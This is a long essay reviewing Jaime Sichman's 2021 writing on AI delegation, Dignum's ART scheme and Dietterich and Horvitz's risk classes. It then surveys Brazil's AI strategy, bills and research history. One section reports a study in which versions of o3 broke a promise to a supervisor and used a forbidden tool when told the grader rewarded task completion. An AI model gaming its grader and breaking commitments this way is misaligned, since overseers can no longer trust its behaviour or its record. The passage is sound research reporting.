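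Sichman would also let delegation grow with trust, as in his example of the professor and the student. This assumes that an agent's past behaviour is a good guide to what it will do with more freedom and less supervision, an assumption he does not examine.

He then turns to sociotechnical systems, in which people and technical components carry out an organisation's tasks together. The idea came from research by London's Tavistock Institute on English coal miners. Its proponents wanted work to be good for the workers as well as productive, instead of making people adapt to the machinery. Call centres and banks are examples. In most such systems, Sichman writes, the technical part supplies information and a person decides. Someone can appeal against a mistaken decision, and the organisation may sanction those involved so that the system does better next time.

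AI allows the technical part to take some of these decisions. Sichman considers this neither good nor bad in itself, but he says that such systems will need other properties found in human interaction. A bank can reprimand a clerk who wrongly refuses a loan. His description of appeals and sanctions suggests that if a program refuses the loan, the customer still needs a person who can reverse the decision, and the bank has to work out whose conduct should change.

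### Dignum's responsible AI

Sichman bases his answer on Dignum's 2019 book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. Dignum argues that ethics belongs in the design process of a system, the system's behaviour, and the professional conduct of its developers. Designers should anticipate a system's consequences for individuals and societies. The system should be able to reason about ethics. Regulation and certification should hold developers to a code of conduct, as in other professions.

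For the design process, Dignum proposes a scheme called ART, after its three principles:

- **Accountability:** the system must be able to explain and justify its decisions to users and others who deal with it.
- **Responsibility:** people have a role in what the system does, and there must be ways to link its decisions to the fair use of data and to the actions of those involved. The system must also be able to answer for a decision and identify errors.
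- **Transparency:** people must be able to inspect and reproduce how the system decides and learns, and to see where its data came from and how it is managed.

All of this is Dignum's, and Sichman clearly admires it. His own addition concerns the system's behaviour. Human societies use norms to make interaction easier, and many norms rest on moral values, so he argues that artificial agents need both. He notes that multi-agent systems researchers had been working on this for more than twenty years. Bazzan and colleagues gave agents moral sentiments in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Cointe and colleagues designed agents that judge the ethics of their own and others' behaviour. Sichman also cites the model he developed with Nardin for sanctioning agents that don't behave as expected.

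This is the most original part of the essay, since it links a general call for ethical AI to a body of technical research. But in much of that research, a programmer writes an agent's norms and reasoning explicitly, whereas a neural network learns its behaviour from data, so its designers cannot insert a norm and know that it will take effect. Sichman recognises part of this difficulty when he describes deep-learning models as black boxes whose internal parameters users hardly understand. He lists workshops on explaining these models and British doctoral centres meant to train 1,000 students, but gives no technical solution.

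The ART scheme also makes it too easy to treat an explanation as accountability. A program may generate a fluent reason for refusing a loan even if no person has to answer for the refusal. Certification and professional rules could help, but Sichman repeats them as Dignum states them, without proposing who should enforce them or what the penalties should be, a problem Brazil's Congress already faced. The essay also includes no cases of AI systems that had harmed people, and a few would make it more persuasive.

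### Five kinds of risk

For the risks, Sichman uses five classes from Dietterich and Horvitz:

- **Bugs:** programming errors, along with the difficulty of guaranteeing that a system built by machine learning will behave properly.
- **Cyberattacks:** for example, an adversary changes a system's behaviour by manipulating its training data.
- **The sorcerer's apprentice:** the system obeys a command literally. Told to reach the airport as quickly as possible, a driverless car might travel at 125 miles per hour.
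- **Shared autonomy:** control has to pass quickly between a person and a machine. Airline accidents have followed misunderstandings when pilots took over from autopilots.
- **Socioeconomic impacts:** automation changes the distribution of jobs and income.

Sichman thinks literal obedience, shared autonomy and socioeconomic impacts deserve the most attention because they are more specific to AI. This ranking is his own. Dietterich and Horvitz also asked for more work on software quality and cybersecurity, with good reason, because both kinds of risk have forms specific to AI. Attackers can corrupt training data, which ordinary software does not have, an example Sichman himself repeats. Conventional testing also does not easily cover behaviour that a system has learned.

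Sichman leaves out Dietterich and Horvitz's remark that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence are variations on the sorcerer's apprentice. The remark complicates his argument, because he quotes his 2016 dismissal of murderous robots immediately before the list of risks, then picks out literal obedience as one of those that matter most. If Dietterich and Horvitz are right, he dismisses the extreme version of a problem and then recommends attention to its everyday version, without explaining how to distinguish the two.

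### Wiener's warning and reward-seeking

The tension is sharper in the essay's last sentence, which quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. Wiener warns that if people use a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interfere with, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. Sichman shortens the quotation. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) added that people might be unable to interfere because the machine's action could be too "fast and irrevocable", and that the purpose must be the real one and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

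Wiener expected the brain to remain better than machines at some level for a long time, and his warning did not depend on machines matching it. His evidence included draughts programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. He imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learns that production should have stopped, and a machine trained on war games that wins on points at the cost of national survival. Sichman could consistently believe that machines that follow instructions literally will cause harm but not extinction. But the size of a robot's cooling system doesn't support that position, which would need an argument about how far the harm can spread.

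Modern training offers a concrete example of Wiener's "imitation". In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developers want good work, but they reward good scores. As long as the score matches what the developers intend, a model that pursues the score looks the same as one that does what they intend.

Højmark and colleagues found a way to separate them. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy was then given a programming task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking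 that promise. They ran the test on an early and a late version from one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which put the model under pressure to falsify regulatory reports. In separate experiments on coding style, the grader's influence also grew during training. When the documents put users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law in conflict, with no grader involved, the model's preferences changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

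The result shows a different form of the literal-obedience risk. Dietterich and Horvitz recommended that AI systems reason about what people intend instead of carrying out commands literally. In one of the published transcripts, the late model noted in its reasoning that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, then that its work is usually graded on whether tests pass, and it broke its promise. It had the information about what its developers wanted but followed the grader. Better understanding of human intentions would not fix that, because the problem is whose goals the system adopts. This is a question of motivational autonomy in Sichman's sense, although no designer chose to grant the system that autonomy.

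The evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the documents described situations similar to the honesty tests. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that the extra training could have changed the models in ways they did not intend. The 87% should not be applied to released models, which have had safety training. Still, the finding is a serious problem for delegating more to a model as trust in it grows. A model that keeps its promises because it expects a grader to reward honesty can build an excellent record, but that record is weak evidence of what it will do when it expects the grader to reward something else.

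## Brazil's AI strategy, AI bills and generative AI, 2021 to 2026

The journal *Estudos Avançados* accepted Sichman's essay on AI and society on 12 March 2021. On 6 April, Brazil's science ministry issued the country's first national AI strategy, the Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial (EBIA). The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, was already considering PL 21/2020, a bill of general AI principles. The essay mentions neither the strategy nor the bill. Sichman cites with approval Virginia Dignum's call to regulate and certify developers. He himself asks only that the people who produce, use and regulate AI create a proper space for discussing its risks.

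Web searches for Sichman's name found no statement by him on EBIA, PL 21/2020, its successor PL 2338/2023, or ChatGPT. He may have commented in a class, hearing or broadcast that the searches missed. Several of his colleagues at USP have spoken on these subjects, but this does not show what he thinks.

Sichman's known position on AI catastrophe is still the one he took in 2016 and repeated in 2021, that silicon computers could hardly power a robot able to wipe out humanity. The slides for a lecture he gave in November 2020, *Inteligência Artificial: Histórico e Perspectivas* (Sichman, 2020), include several credited to Fabio Cozman, who made them for a round table in 2015. These list an "explosion" of superintelligence and killer robots with three exclamation marks each, then describe autonomous weapons as "serious", privacy and out-of-control machinery as "more serious" and unemployment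 as "really serious". Another of Cozman's slides has the question of whether society should control or ban AI, with the answer "Maybe yes; I don't see how." Sichman evidently thought these slides worth showing, but he may not agree with every line. The slide on how much to delegate to machines has no such credit, and nor does the closing one, which reads only "we must reason about these issues".

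Cozman also complained in his slides that research on AI and jobs covered mainly rich countries, and he called for a discussion of policies for Brazil. Sichman didn't take that up in the essay he wrote a few months later.

### The 2023 radio interview

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. On 23 February 2023 Rádio USP, the university's radio station, published an interview with Sichman about machine learning, *"Machine learning" pode ser aplicado até mesmo na medicina* (Ueno, 2023), conducted by Alessandra Ueno. Sichman doesn't mention ChatGPT in the interview.

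He returns to the holiday from his essay. Nobody can program a computer to identify the best possible travel package, he says, but one can show it millions of packages that similar customers have taken, so that it learns what would suit a given customer. Besides reinforcement learning, he describes supervised learning, in which the system generalises from examples of inputs paired with the right outputs, and unsupervised learning, in which it looks for patterns in the inputs by itself. (ChatGPT's developers used versions of supervised and reinforcement learning, training a model to predict the next word of a text and then adjusting it with people's ratings of its answers.)

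He expects machine learning to have a greater social impact, citing driverless cars and facial recognition. He says many academics now want models to be accurate and also to explain their outputs to users. Systems should also protect data privacy and use a broad set of data to avoid bias.

The advice about broad data is correct but incomplete. A face-recognition system trained mostly on light-skinned faces will improve if its developers add faces with other skin tones. But a bank that refused good borrowers from poor districts for twenty years can have complete records, and a model trained on them will reject those borrowers too. The travel example has the same weakness, since what similar customers bought is only a stand-in for what was best for them.

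In the interview, Rodrigo Calado, a professor of medicine who worked on a program for diagnosing bone marrow failure, asks whether the doctor or whoever manages the software is to blame for a wrong diagnosis. Congress had been working on this question of liability since before Sichman's essay.

### The strategy and the investment plan

EBIA has nine themes, including regulation, education and public security, and 73 proposed actions. Gontijo, a science ministry official, presented its aims to the Chamber in July 2021 in *Estratégia Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial*. They include contributing to ethical principles for responsible AI, sustaining investment in research, providing training, and removing barriers to innovation. The text published that month in the official gazette (Diário Oficial da União, 2021) lists the need to combine AI with human judgement among the main open questions.

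That is close to Sichman's concern with how much to delegate. EBIA also proposes criteria for human intervention when an automated decision could seriously harm someone. But it is a ministerial strategy and gives people harmed by such decisions no new rights.

EBIA had a mixed reception. Nunes (2021), in the *Época Negócios* article *Estratégia Brasileira para IA é um passo importante*, reported that technology businesses were pleased to have a formal strategy, but that it had come three years late and already needed updating. The more damaging criticism was that most of its 73 actions had no deadline, budget or measure of success. The ministry responded by treating EBIA as a starting point and reporting on it as work proceeded. Its 61-page *Relatório de Acompanhamento das Atividades* (MCTI) for 2022 covers each theme in turn. Without targets, such a report can document the ministries' activity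 but not whether it succeeded.

The Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial (PBIA), the federal investment plan for 2024 to 2028, was a better answer. The government presented it in July 2024 as *IA para o Bem de Todos*, "AI for the good of all" (Conselho Nacional de Ciência e Tecnologia, 2024). It has a budget of about R$23 billion and includes a supercomputer, large-scale training, and advanced language models in Portuguese built on Brazilian data. Valadares, a ministry director, writes in *Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* that 300 people from 117 institutions helped prepare the plan and that the process included six workshops.

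Critics of PBIA objected that much of the money was credit for companies or came from existing science funds. Its defenders could reply that a plan that assigns sums to actions at least lets people check what happened. Business innovation gets about R$13.8 billion, or 60%, while support for regulation and governance gets about R$103 million, less than half of one per cent. Regulation costs less than supercomputers, so the shares don't measure priorities exactly, but PBIA is a plan for building AI and leaves its supervision to legislation.

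### The two bills

The Chamber passed PL 21/2020 in September 2021. In the Senate, a commission of jurists held hearings in 2022 and drafted a replacement, which became PL 2338/2023. The Senate passed that bill in December 2024.

| | EBIA | PL 21/2020 (Chamber text) | PL 2338/2023 (Senate text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supervises AI systems | Nobody new; the ministry tracks the strategy itself | Existing regulators, each in its own sector | The data protection authority, working with sector regulators |
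| What people may learn | No new right | That they are dealing with an AI system and who operates it; its general criteria, if it could seriously affect fundamental rights | That they are dealing with an AI system; if it is high-risk, an explanation of the decision, a way to contest it, and human review |
| Autonomous systems | Proposes criteria for human intervention | No separate rules | Prohibits autonomous weapons, but exempts systems used only for national defence; treats driverless vehicles in public places as high-risk if they could injure people |

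Sichman's essay describes organisations in which a person can appeal against a mistaken decision. Brazil's data protection law already provided part of this by letting people request a review of decisions made solely by a computer, including decisions about their credit. But a presidential veto in 2019 removed the requirement that a human carry out the review, so a program could do it instead. PL 2338/2023 would restore human review for the systems it counts as high-risk, while PL 21/2020 would not.

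Both bills put duties on those who develop or operate AI systems, usually companies. Neither would license individual developers, though Dignum's proposal suggests this by comparing them with other professions. The bills' approach is probably better for loan software, since dozens of people may have worked on it and the bank decided to use it. But it means that an engineer who objects to an unsafe design has no professional code to cite, unlike a civil engineer.

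Critics of PL 21/2020 complained mainly that it set out principles with few enforceable duties. It also made fault the default basis for liability outside consumer cases, so an injured person would have to show negligence in a system they could not examine. Supporters replied that the technology was changing too fast for detailed rules, that heavy obligations would hurt Brazilian start-ups most, and that sector regulators could add requirements later. The argument about speed has some force, since the Chamber voted 14 months before ChatGPT appeared and its text mentions chatbots only in a provision that people should know when they are talking to one.

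But Cristina Godoy, a law professor then studying banks' use of facial recognition in granting loans, argued in *Pesquisa FAPESP*, the research foundation's magazine, that continued uncertainty about the rules could harm citizens. The specialists whom Pesquisa FAPESP (2023) interviewed also wanted a law to leave room for innovation, and the magazine noted that nobody can foresee every risk.

Technology and industry groups objected that the assessments and record-keeping required by PL 2338/2023 would be expensive, and that its fines, up to R$50 million or 2% of revenue for each violation, would discourage investment. Civil society groups objected that senators had weakened the bill, in particular by taking social media recommendation systems off the high-risk list. The bill's defenders reply to industry that most of the duties apply only to high-risk uses, and that the bill provides for supervised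 testing and lighter treatment of small firms. Their reply to civil society is weaker, because the change helped secure the votes to pass the bill. The Senate text also has rules for generative AI, including payment to the owners of copyrighted works used in training, which became a separate dispute.

The bill classifies systems by their use and potential harm, and gives little weight to their autonomy. That is sensible for most products, but it leaves out the case Sichman worries about. A travel agent program that buys the wrong ticket without asking isn't high-risk under the Senate text, so whether it must wait for confirmation depends on its designer and ordinary consumer law.

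Open multi-agent systems are harder still, because the bill divides duties among the developer, the distributor and the organisation that puts a system to use. Suppose agents for an airline, a hotel and a traveller form a coalition while running, and each works as its owner intended, but the combined booking is useless. No one developed or deployed the coalition. A court could still divide the loss among the owners, but it would need to know what commitments each agent had made to the others. An explicit organisational model with a record of sanctions, of the kind Sichman and his colleagues designed, would supply that evidence, but the bill does not require one.

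A special committee of the Chamber began work on PL 2338/2023 in May 2025, and the bill had not become law by the end of that year. If the Chamber amends the bill, the Senate must vote on the changes before it goes to the president.

### Sichman's place in AI research at USP

USP has been one of the main places for discussing these texts, largely through C4AI. FAPESP's *Center for Artificial Intelligence (C4AI)* gives the centre's term as August 2020 to July 2025, and names Cozman as coordinator and IBM Brazil as business partner. A month after EBIA came out, C4AI held a round table on it with Cozman, André Carlos de Carvalho, Glauco Arbix and Paulo Alvim. In October 2021 it hosted Eduardo Bismarck, the deputy who wrote PL 21/2020, and in March 2023 it held a session on what ChatGPT meant for the university. C4AI's *Events History*, which runs to mid-2023, does not name Sichman as a speaker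 at any of these events.

Sichman is listed as a member of C4AI's *KEML* group, led by Cozman and Sarajane Marques Peres, on a team list that appears to date from 2024. KEML stands for knowledge-enhanced machine learning, which tries to combine learning from data with explicitly represented knowledge. The group suits Sichman, who has spent his career representing agents' plans and duties explicitly. He is not on the team list for C4AI's *AI Humanity* group, which studies the social side of AI under Arbix and João Paulo Veiga.

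USP's Institute of Advanced Studies, which publishes *Estudos Avançados*, has a separate study group on responsible AI. The group's 2023/2024 membership list, *Integrantes do Grupo de Estudos IA Responsável*, does not include Sichman either. Nine people, including Carvalho but not Sichman, wrote the Brazilian Computer Society's proposals for a national AI plan, *Plano de Inteligência Artificial da Sociedade Brasileira de Computação* (Paes, Silva and colleagues, 2024).

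His own posts have been in research administration. According to his biography on BrCris, a Brazilian research database, he coordinated the computer society's AI committee from 2000 to 2002, sat on its council from 2005 to 2009, and directed USP's Electronic Computing Center from 2010 to 2013. When the 2021 essay appeared, he was head of his department and president of the Escola Politécnica's research committee. In May 2024, he was a general chair of AAMAS, the main international conference on multi-agent systems, in Auckland, as Poli-USP (2024) reported in *Docente da Poli-USP é um dos General Chairs em Conferência Internacional*.

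### A history of AI research in Brazil

Sichman also helped write a history of academic AI in Brazil, a field he had helped to organise. "Trajetória acadêmica da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil" is a chapter in the 2021 book *Inteligência Artificial*, edited by Cozman, Plonski and Neri. Anna Helena Reali Costa, Leliane Nunes de Barros, Solange Oliveira Rezende, Sichman and Hugo Neri wrote the chapter.

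Costa and her co-authors trace the first Brazilian master's dissertation in AI to 1971, when Emmanuel Lopes Passos wrote on automatic theorem proving at the Catholic University in Rio de Janeiro. A research community took longer to form. In 1984 Philippe Navaux, of the federal university in Porto Alegre, suggested a national symposium to two colleagues, Antonio Carlos Rocha Costa and Rosa Maria Vicari, who organised it. A programme committee of 35 researchers from ten institutions selected 14 papers. Many of the country's AI pioneers met for the first time at the symposium, which took place only two years after the first European AI conference and four after the first American one.

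They divide what followed into three periods, according to the symposium's language, reach and main approach:

| Period | Language and reach | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1994 | Portuguese, national | Symbolic: explicit rules and logic |
| 1995–2012 | English, international | Symbolic and neural networks |
| 2013 onwards, as BRACIS | English, international | Neural networks |

Sichman was general chair of the symposium in 2000 and programme co-chair in 2006, both in the middle period. Brazilians also began to publish in the field's leading journal, *Artificial Intelligence*, during that period. The first articles, by Alexandre Linhares and by Cozman, appeared in 2000, and Brazilians have published four or five a year there since.

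Using one conference series gives the chapter a consistent record over 35 years, but only of what academics submitted to that conference. The record contains little about AI inside companies, and some specialists, including those in multi-agent systems, had their own workshops. Early attendance figures do show some industry interest, with public and private companies supplying none of the participants in 1984, 14% in 1985 and 40% in 1986. Costa and her co-authors attribute this rise to the promise of expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning in a narrow field.

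The symposium began in the same year as Brazil's national informatics policy, which reserved the domestic computer market for Brazilian-owned firms until October 1992. According to the chapter, the policy increased interest in software, including AI, as well as hardware. PBIA is also meant to strengthen national "sovereignty" in AI, but by funding computers, training and Portuguese-language models instead of keeping foreign suppliers out.
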